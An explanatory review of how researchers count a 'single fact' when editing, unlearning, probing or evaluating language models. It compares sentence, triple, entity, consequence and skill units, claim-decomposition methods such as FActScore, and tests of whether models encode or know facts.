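# What counts as a single piece of knowledge when editing, removing or probing language models

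## One fact, counted five ways

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state many facts. Some go out of date and others are private or dangerous, so researchers have developed methods for changing or removing particular facts in a trained model, and for checking whether the model has them. Every such method depends on what counts as one fact. Researchers define this differently, often without saying how, and the same model can then count as successfully changed under one definition and unchanged under another.

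### Why a fact in a model has no fixed edges

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large collection of numbers called weights. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) explains that, during training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make the probability of the true next token as high as possible.

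This procedure produces no list of facts. The teaching puzzle described in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) includes a card on this point, titled "ChatGPT is not a database". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) observed that GPT models reliably continue the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Yet the weights contain no entry for the tower that someone could rewrite. Some experimental designs, such as the one in *Co-LMLM* (2026), move facts out of the weights into a separate store that people can edit. In an ordinary model, the facts are implicit in the weights and mixed with what the model has learned about language.

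A database gives the same answer however a user words the query, because every query reads the same entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models behave this way. They put 230 facts into six formats, including open questions, multiple-choice questions and statements to verify, and followed two models through training. Once a model could retrieve a fact in one format and had become competent at another, it should have been able to retrieve the fact in the second format too. The smaller model failed to do so on time in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. In four other models, the researchers found components needed to retrieve a fact in one format but not in the others. In one of these models, switching off the components cut accuracy on the chosen fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other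 facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a minimal set of layers, the successive stages of a model's computation, that still completes a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved using a different set of layers. This is in tension with the earlier result of Meng and colleagues, who traced recall to the middle layers and changed facts by rewriting weights in just one of them. To reconcile the two results, Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may work because it intervenes at a stage the computation has to pass through, whether or not the knowledge is stored there.

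An investigator therefore defines "a fact in the model" by choosing some wordings and a rule for judging the answers. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives one such rule. A piece of knowledge has many possible records, such as sentences, questions or images that express it, and a model masters the piece if it correctly fills the blank in a record. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly counts a fact as stored when the model completes one matching prompt correctly, but it counts an edit as successful only if the model gives the new answer on every prompt in a set.

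### Editing, unlearning, probing and evaluating

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a fact, without retraining it from scratch and, ideally, without affecting anything unrelated.

Unlearning removes some knowledge or ability from a trained model. The developer supplies a forget set of examples that the model should lose and a retain set of examples that it should keep. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version in which these two sets divide up the entire training corpus, and the ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining costs too much and the full corpus is usually unavailable, so in practice developers work with much smaller collections of passages or questions.

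Probing tests what a model knows. An investigator can question the model or train a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output. Meng and colleagues caution that what a classifier detects may have little to do with how the model behaves.

Capability evaluation measures an ability by scoring a model on a set of tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends it "to assess potentially dangerous behaviours", as quoted in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

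### The five counts

Suppose a developer wants a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the replacement that Meng and colleagues used, or wants to remove the tower's location from the model entirely. The criteria for success depend on what the developer takes the fact to be.

| The fact as | Edited when | Removed when |
|---|---|---|
| a sentence | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" continues with "Paris" | the same words no longer continue with "Seattle" |
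| a triple | every wording of the question gets "Paris", and other facts stand | no wording gets "Seattle", and other facts stand |
| one of all the facts about the tower | every fact on an agreed list has its new value | the model can state nothing on the list |
| a fact with what follows from it | the country and the time zone fit Paris as well | the model can neither state the city nor work it out |
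| an exercise of a skill | the score on geography questions moves as intended | the score falls to the level of guessing |

Counting sentences is attractive because anyone can check the result without judging meaning. Editing research starts from a similar unit. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an editing instance as one query with one desired answer, then adds reworded queries as a further requirement. Yan and colleagues describe an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica but frequently fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia" instead. Similarly, if a model finished the sentence about the Space Needle with "Paris" but sent a tourist who wanted to see the tower to Seattle, the developer would have changed the sentence but not the triple.

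A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The tower and the city are entities, which are the people, places, organisations and things that facts are about. A triple stands for every wording of one fact and for nothing else, so an edit has to apply to paraphrases without changing other facts. Leaving other facts unchanged can be the harder part. When Meng and colleagues put new facts into the model GPT-J by ordinary further training, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100% of the edited sentences, but also on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. For an edit to the Space Needle's location, these would be prompts about other landmarks in Seattle.

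Triples also don't specify the direction in which a model stores a fact. A database row can be read from either end, but in a GPT model, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations. Meng and colleagues needed two edits to change both, so a developer who treats the triple as one fact may change it in only one direction.

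If we count by entity, a single piece of knowledge is everything about the Space Needle, including its location, its height of 605 feet and its opening for the 1962 World's Fair. This count suits removal requests, most obviously from a person who wants all information about them removed from a model. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) aims to identify the complete set of facts about an entity and remove them all. Editing at this scale would mean replacing the whole set of facts about the tower.

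A removal can succeed by the entity count and fail by the triple count, so the entity count is not simply a stricter version of the triple count. If a model loses everything about the Space Needle, the entity has been removed, but removing a single triple should have left the height and the opening year intact. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found a similar result in real models. They used six methods to remove facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a small Llama model, then asked about the space shuttle itself, for instance the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of these questions correctly. After four of the six methods, it answered none correctly.

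Facts also have consequences. If the tower is in Seattle, it is in Washington state and on Pacific Time. *A²TGPO* (2026) reproduces a question from the Bamboogle test set that asks for the capital of the state where the Space Needle stands. To answer Olympia, a model has to connect the tower to the state and the state to its capital. An edit might change the triple but not its consequences, so that the model says the tower is in Paris however the user words the question, yet still gives its local time as Pacific. Removal has the opposite problem, because a model that still connects the tower with the 1962 World's Fair, and the fair with Seattle, can infer the location that was supposedly removed. Someone has to decide how far to follow these consequences. In logic, the deductive closure of a set of facts is the set together with everything that follows from it by stated rules.

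Finally, a researcher may care about "Seattle" only as one correct answer from a model that is good at geography. On a test of 500 geography questions with four options each, perfectly removing the Space Needle's location lowers the model's score by one question, or 0.2 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. Conversely, a model whose score has collapsed to 25%, the level expected from guessing, may still finish the sentence about the Space Needle correctly.

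### Target unit, training unit and test unit

These different ways of counting do harm mainly when a single project mixes them. A project to edit or remove knowledge involves three separate choices of unit. The target unit is what the person requesting the work wants changed, removed or tested, such as everything about one person. The training unit is what the method optimises on, such as one sentence with one answer. The test unit is what earns one point of the score, such as one question answered correctly.

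The training unit is visible in the usual objective for unlearning. In simpler notation than Xu and colleagues use, the method looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} U(x, \theta) \;+\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} K(x, \theta)$$

Here F is the forget set and R is the retain set. The first term is the average of an unlearning loss, U, over the examples in F, and lowering it suppresses those examples. The second is the average of a keeping loss, K, over the examples in R, and lowering it preserves them. The training unit is *x*, a single passage or question. No term represents a fact, so whether the fact is removed along with the listed examples depends on how far the change generalises. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish the "real" forget set, the passages that occur in the training corpus, from an "ideal" one that also includes paraphrases and logical consequences.

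A list of facts to unlearn can also fail to match what the model learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) introduces the term forget-set misalignment for this mismatch. The list may omit things the model has memorised, or include things it was never trained on. Including the latter can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is, because a model that fails on them after unlearning would have failed on them before.

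Peleg and colleagues measured how much the test unit matters by asking about each of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster in several ways. For example, a direct question asked how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reversed question gave the 73 seconds and asked which shuttle it was, and an indirect question referred to the disaster of January 1986 instead of naming the shuttle. One of the methods they tested, RMU, pushes the model's activations on forget-set text in a random direction. After RMU, direct questions still recovered one of the 25 facts (4%). Direct and indirect questions together recovered 80%, and reversed questions recovered 100%. A developer who scored only direct questions would have reported almost complete removal.

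Three of the other methods lowered the score on reversed questions to 12% or less, so a high score is not inevitable, even though these questions may be easier. Few space shuttles have broken apart, so a model might guess the answer, and the original model scored 100% on reversed questions against 92% on direct ones.

Those models had trained on an earlier dataset. When Peleg and colleagues switched to their own training data, which includes reversed questions, the share of facts revealed on reversed questions fell from 92% to zero with a method called NPO, but only from 100% to 96% with RMU. The new data also differ from the old in other ways, so the reversed questions may not account for all of NPO's improvement.

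Gu and colleagues show an edited model that writes the new answer, "DC Universe", when generating text but picks the old answer, "New Gods", when both are options in a multiple-choice question. If the target unit is what the model treats as true, a score based only on written answers overstates how well the edit worked.

A model can also fail every question about a fact and still give a raised probability to the sentence that states it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on models that learned new facts one after another, in one condition from repeated statements. Later facts displaced earlier ones, so that for some of them the model could not answer any of the held-out questions. Yet the statements of those facts kept about 69% of their initial gain in log-probability from training. Whether the model had forgotten these facts therefore depends on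 the scoring, since it mostly retained them when scored by the statement. In about 69% of its answers to the failed questions, the model gave the newest fact it had learned.

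## Splitting a text into separate facts

Developers who need to change or remove a model's knowledge rarely receive it as a list of facts. More often they get a news article that makes an old answer wrong, or a request to remove everything about a person, and someone has to divide that material into separate facts. The most developed techniques for this come from factuality scoring, which measures how much of a model's writing is true. A language model splits a text into short claims, which researchers call claim decomposition, and a person or a second model checks each claim against a reference.

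### Scoring a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its usual form. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Other annotators then marked whether Wikipedia supported each fact. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a response *y*, and *C* is the reference, the score of the response is

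$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

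The formula gives every atomic fact the same weight, which Min and colleagues list among their assumptions. The score therefore depends on how many facts the splitter makes out of each part of the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". A splitter could keep it whole or make three claims of it, about the medal, the venue and the date. If only the date is wrong, the whole sentence scores 0 out of 1, while the three claims score 2 out of 3.

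The score also depends on how the claims are worded. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that the FActScore prompt often produces claims that build on one another. In this example, the claims would be that she was a medallist, that she was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships, and that she was a medallist there in 1986. If only the event is wrong, the last two claims are both false and the score is 1 out of 3. With the event and the year in separate claims, the score would be 2 out of 3.

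### What counts as one claim

"One piece of information" leaves the size of a claim open, so Wanner and colleagues looked for a stricter definition in philosophy. For Bertrand Russell, an atomic fact is a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. Wanner and colleagues combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of sentence meaning that treats events as individuals as well. It breaks a sentence into one-place predicates, which express properties, and two-place predicates, which express relations. "The Space Needle opened in Seattle in 1962" becomes

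$$\exists e\,[\text{opening}(e) \wedge \text{of}(e, \text{Space Needle}) \wedge \text{in}(e, \text{Seattle}) \wedge \text{year}(e, 1962)]$$

In words, there was an event *e*, *e* was an opening, the thing that opened was the Space Needle, *e* took place in Seattle, and *e* happened in 1962. In ordinary English, this gives about three claims: the tower opened, it opened in Seattle, and it opened in 1962.

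Translating the formula into separate English sentences loses information, because every part of the formula refers to the same event and the sentences don't have to. Suppose an athlete won a medal at the European Championships in 1990 and another medal elsewhere in 1986. It is true that she was a medallist, that she won a medal at the European Championships, and that she won a medal in 1986, but it is false that she won a medal at the European Championships in 1986.

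Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand according to this theory and gave them to a language model as examples. They then compared this method with earlier ones on the same set of biographies, which 12 models had written about 500 people. The average number of claims per biography was 20.2 with a prompt from the WiCE fact-checking dataset, 32.9 with another earlier prompt, and 43.5 with their own. The average FActScore of the same texts ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method used to split them.

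The number of claims explains little of that range, since the methods with the fewest and the most claims both produced a score of 33.0%. The low of 24.1% came from PredPatt, a grammar-based tool that turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Only 86% of its claims followed from the source sentence. Without PredPatt, the scores run from 33.0% to 35.3%. A poor splitter can still change how models rank. PredPatt put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4, while every other method put GPT-4 ahead. For editing and unlearning, the number of claims is the larger concern, because each claim may become an edit or an example in the forget set. One method split GPT-4's biographies into 36 claims each, and another split them into 78.

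Gunjal and Durrett argue that claims can also be too small. Nobody can check "She was a medallist" without knowing who she is. Replacing "She" with "Ann Jansson" may not be enough, because a checker could find documents about someone else with that name. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is specific enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and club would make the claim more specific, but a document would then have to confirm those details too in order to support it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two criteria for what they call a molecular fact. It has to keep its original meaning when read alone, and of the rewrites that do this, it should be the one that the most documents support.

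To see what happens when a rewrite adds too much, they rewrote claims from ChatGPT's answers so that each could stand alone. When a rewrite included a neighbouring fact, they generated evidence that supported the original claim but not the added fact. With a loose rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with a stricter prompt. On inspection, 72.5% and 43.8% of these rewrites, respectively, contained more than they needed.

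A forget set could also include facts that the developer didn't mean to remove. "The Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is 605 feet tall" is easy to understand alone, but a developer who wanted to remove only the height would be training on the location too.

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as one that is indivisible, keeps the meaning of the original, is worth checking, and makes sense without context. Annotators used this definition to split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims. Even after training on part of this data, a small Llama model only partly reproduced the annotators' lists, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 41% for exact wording and 66% for close similarity. Larger current models may do better.

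Models are much better at keeping to the source. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 machine-made claims by hand and found that one claim misstated the source and 13 needed context to make sense.

### Attempts to settle the size

Grammar is one way to settle the size of a claim. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, parse each claim and split it if it contains, for example, two clauses that each have their own subject and verb. They deliberately don't split joined nouns, so "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" would pass as one claim, although Wanner and colleagues give this sentence as an example of a claim that still needs splitting.

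Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, scores the whole list instead. Completeness is the probability that the claims together support the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. The third measure, semantic entropy, penalises repetition. A model groups claims that imply one another, and if *P(C)* is the share of claims in group *C*, the entropy is

$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

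Ten paraphrases of one claim form a single group and score 0, while ten unrelated claims score log 10, or about 2.3, so the measure favours long lists without overlap. Huang trained a small model to do well on all three measures, and it reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness. Huang gave the claims to seven automatic checkers, but all were less accurate than when they judged the unsplit text. The best checker's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang blames the rule for combining the verdicts, under which a text passes only if every claim passes.

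In medicine, larger units can work better. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped 5,755 existing atomic claims from 276 medical answers by hand into 2,524 snippets. A snippet keeps together clauses that depend on each other, such as a laboratory value and its reference range, or a recommendation and the condition under which it applies. If a splitter turns "A because B" into two separate claims, a checker may accept both even if B doesn't cause A.

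With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the F1 score for detecting false claims rose from 0.321 on atomic claims to 0.431 on snippets. In the cases where snippets merge several claims, rewording the atomic claims more clearly without grouping them recovered about a quarter of the gain, and the rest came from the grouping. All six checkers did better on human-made snippets than on atomic claims. When GPT-5.4 made the snippets by grouping atomic claims, four of the six did worse than on the atomic claims. On a dataset of mostly single-sentence health claims, grouping made no difference for GPT-5.4 because there was little to group.

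The best size therefore depends on the checker as well as the text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a splitter trained with rewards that depended on a particular checker, and reports that fact-checking scores rose by up to 6.24 points. This approach makes sense for catching errors, but the resulting list of facts partly reflects the checker, so there is no particular reason to expect its units to be suitable for planning edits or removals.

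### The same choice in editing

Editing research mostly avoided this problem by starting from facts already in triples. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested what happened when the update arrived as text. It supplied each update in three forms: one curated triple, a passage containing the same fact, and all the triples that ChatGPT extracted from the passage. It then asked the edited model about only the curated fact. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the new answer in a test with invented facts, such as the iPhone 5 being made by Iveco.

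| Editing method | One curated triple | Raw passage | All extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (rewrites weights in one layer) | 99.6% | not possible | 16.7% |
| MEMIT (rewrites weights in several layers) | 99.5% | not possible | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 98.7% | 2.7% | 21.0% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 86.0% | 17.9% | 21.2% |
| IKE (puts the new fact in the prompt) | 89.6% | 74.2% | 47.1% |

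ROME and MEMIT can't use a passage, because their calculations need a subject, a relation and an object. ROME's success rate on GPT-J fell from 99.6% to 2.3% with triples extracted from Wikipedia passages about real events. IKE performed best with passages, but it works by looking up the text, not by changing the model's weights.

These figures are out of date, because the models are from 2019 to 2023 and researchers have since developed methods that edit whole passages. But the explanation for the failures still matters. Wu and colleagues examined 100 failed MEMIT edits and traced 22 to incomplete or ambiguous triples. In the other 78, the edited model gave the old answer or an irrelevant one. They attribute these 78 failures to the number of triples in each edit.

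The direction of the triples may also have mattered. In the paper's example, the curated triple is (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak), and the test question asks who heads the government of the United Kingdom. ChatGPT extracted (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom), which has Sunak as its subject instead of the country. Since GPT models store the two directions separately, an edit could succeed on the extracted triple and the model could still answer the test question wrongly.

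### What a triple leaves out

Even a perfect extractor would lose information, because a triple has room for only three things. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) drops both the date and the exclusion. The paper's format keeps the triple and adds qualifiers for time, place, cause, sequence, source, and constraints or attributes. Of the facts extracted from 157 ChatGPT biographies in this format, 44% had at least one qualifier.

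The triple and each qualifier are scored separately, so a fact with *m* qualifiers is worth *m* + 1 points. If only the year is wrong in the French example, the fact gets 2 out of 3. Liu and colleagues compared these scores with human scores for the same biographies. With their main model, the average error was 0.082, against 0.085 for plain triples and 0.090 for full sentences. The differences are small, and the human scores are based on FActScore's way of splitting. The qualifiers made a clearer difference on longer answers about abstract subjects, where 98.5% of the extracted facts matched the source, compared with 92.9% for plain triples. For short claims that came with their evidence, checking the claim without splitting it still worked best, with an F1 score of 86.2% against 85.9%.

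When editing a model, each qualifier missing from a triple leaves a decision open. A triple doesn't record its source, so you can't tell from it whether something is true or was only reported by a newspaper. It doesn't record degree either, so "often causes drowsiness" and "rarely causes drowsiness" can both become (drug, causes, drowsiness). Editing benchmarks also contain facts that are vague in this way. Conditions matter most where advice depends on the person. In the medical data of Iqbal and colleagues, 4.9% of snippets had one verdict as general statements and a different one for the patient in question.

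Time affects almost any update. Wu and colleagues collected the dates when each office-holder started and finished, with Boris Johnson leaving in September 2022 and Rishi Sunak starting in October, but the triple they edit and the question they ask contain no date. A model that answers "Rishi Sunak" after the edit passes, whether or not it can still identify Johnson as prime minister in 2020.

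## Testing whether a model has a given fact

A developer with a list of facts has to check which ones the model has, because the list may include facts the model never learned (a form of forget-set misalignment). Researchers disagree about how many questions a model must answer correctly to count as having a fact, and about whether its answers are the right evidence.

### From one wording to several

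In 2019, Petroni and colleagues introduced a fill-in-the-blank test called LAMA, which much of the later work on probing and editing followed. They took facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples, and turned them into sentences with a gap at the end, such as "The capital of Germany is". A model that filled the gap correctly counted as knowing the fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that one successful wording is enough under this rule. Elazar and colleagues had shown the weakness of this rule in 2021 with ParaRel, a collection of reworded prompts. They found that models could give different answers to prompts with the same meaning. For example, a model might answer "Berlin" to the prompt above but "Hamburg" to "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

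According to Fierro and colleagues, editing studies usually test for the old fact with one wording and for the new fact with several, as Yan and colleagues do.

### Definitions that require related facts

Fierro and colleagues also turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. They asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with a short version of each from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

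| A model knows a fact if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| the fact is true and the model believes it, with everything that follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| the fact is true, the model believes it, and the belief has a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| the fact is in the model's store of knowledge, with no further condition | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
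| the fact is true and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the model probably knows both the fact and the relevant facts that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The survey doesn't settle whether knowing one fact requires knowing others, because its short version of the true-belief definition didn't mention what follows from the fact. When asked whether today's language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

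The true-belief definition is the strictest about related facts. To know that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a model must also place it in Washington state and believe nothing that implies it is elsewhere. Fierro and colleagues tested a small Llama 3 model on the fact that platypuses are mammals. According to its answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore doesn't know the fact by the true-belief definition, but it does by the definition that requires only probable knowledge of relevant consequences, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

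The milder verdict seems better here, because many people who know what a platypus is would also say that mammals don't lay eggs. Even a strict tester can check only some of a fact's consequences, and the verdict will depend on which ones.

### Encoding a fact and knowing it

A model that fails a question may never have learned the answer, or may have learned it but be unable to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues designed a test that separates these two cases. In their terms, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a setting that resembles its training text, and knows the fact if it can answer questions about it without that help.

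They took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training data. An automated pipeline sampled 10,000 pages and looked for facts that are hard to guess and don't change over time. It discarded a fact if any of its questions turned out to be ambiguous in a web search. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten questions:

- Two questions test encoding. In one, the model sees the original text up to the point just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence of that text.
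- Four questions test knowing, with no text to help. Two are direct questions, which ask for the entity that comes later in the source. Two are reverse questions, which ask for the one that comes first. Each pair has one question close to the source's wording and one in more natural wording.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the knowledge questions with the answer among the options.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without "thinking", meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This produced about 4.5 million responses, which another model graded. If *g(q)* is the share of gradable responses to question *q* that are correct, *E* is the set of encoding questions about a fact and *Q* is the set of knowledge questions, then

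$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

Encoding questions never allow thinking, because a model might then work out an answer that it hadn't stored.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking, and still failed on 11% to 12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded from 85% to 23%, but failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from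 the least-viewed.

The counting rule may produce part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Under the same assumption of independence, success rates of 96% on popular facts and 89% on rare ones would mean that it knew 85% and 63% of them, while encoding nearly all of both. In practice, models tend to pass or fail questions about the same fact together, so chance must explain less of the gap than these figures suggest.

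The results with thinking are better evidence that the distinction is real. Of the facts they didn't know without thinking, models built for thinking recovered 40% to 65% of those they had encoded and 5% to 20% of those they hadn't. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored, because these facts don't need several steps of reasoning. They accept that inference could explain some of the difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

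Rewording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests, which compared the overall distributions of scores for the two styles of question. A model could fail on different facts in each style and still have similar distributions, so this result may not contradict ParaRel, even though it appears to.

### Direction

Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million triples from the database Wikidata, then tested them on facts missing from the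 training data. The models had more trouble reversing a triple from the training data than combining two relations into a new one.

The newer models in Calderon and colleagues' study still show the problem in a milder form. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Thinking narrowed the difference from 9 points to 2. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it.

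Success on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that the model has stored the reverse association. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which requires only the direct association.

Developers are safest treating the two directions as one target unit and at least two test units. Someone who asks for a change wants it to hold whether a question starts from the tower or the city. But a model can pass in one direction and fail in the other, and the GPT model described in the first section needed a separate edit for each. The reverse question is also harder to write, because "What is in Seattle?" has thousands of answers, while "Where is the Space Needle?" has one. To get a single answer, the tester has to add something, such as the 1962 World's Fair, and the question then depends on that fact too.

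### Knowledge a model holds but does not say

Whichever direction the questions take, these tests depend on what a model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask instead whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair each correct answer *a* with each plausible wrong answer *ã*. If *S* is a score for an answer, computed from the model, and Ω is the set of pairs, then

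$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\,]$$

For each wording of a question, a test can pair correct answers with incorrect ones and measure the share of pairs in which the model ranks the correct answer higher. The average of this share over all wordings is *K*, the degree to which the model knows the fact. Knowledge is perfect if *K* equals 1.

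The result depends on the choice of score *S*. An external score uses only output probabilities, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score uses the model's activations. For example, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

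The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. *K* was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best external score, though the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

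One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma was most likely to write "BMW". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all the wrong answers, so *K* was 1. But it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which is below even odds. An answer can rank above its rivals without scoring highly, and unlearning tests with a confidence threshold use the score. The ranking also depends on the rivals. With only "Volvo" and "BMW engines" as candidates, all the scores would have given much the same ranking.

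The definition covers every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one per fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this knowledge may not be hidden, because a different prompt would bring it out. The caution from Meng and colleagues about classifiers also applies here. When Gekhman and colleagues used their classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

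Activations can also show how firmly a model holds an answer that it does give. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, recorded the model's internal state just before it answered. They then varied the question's phrasing, format, context or language, and measured how far the state moved. Most of the movement was common to all facts, so they removed that part. They divided the rest by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. If *d* is the result, the stability score is

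$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

A score of 0.5 means changing the question moves the state as far as switching to a different fact typically would. The average score for factual items was below 0.5 in nine of the 16 models tested.

Stability partly predicts whether a correct answer will survive when the item is varied. Shi and colleagues took items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form, then tested the model on kinds of variation they hadn't used to compute the stability score. Accuracy was 83.8% for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones, in a set that mixed facts with mathematics problems. The measure seems less useful as a warning sign for one particular fact. When a predictor of which answers would change already took account of the model, the relation and the type of variation, adding the movement specific to each fact raised its AUROC by only 1.2 points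 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

### Asking for everything at once

A developer who wants to remove a model's facts about a person can't write a question for each one, because nobody knows in advance which facts the model has. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to list every fact they had about an entity, as triples. They compared the lists with Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents for each entity. Precision is the share of listed triples that these sources support, and recall is the share of triples from the sources that the list covers. GPT-5.4 had the best balance, with 67.1% precision and 26.4% recall, and no model reached 35% recall.

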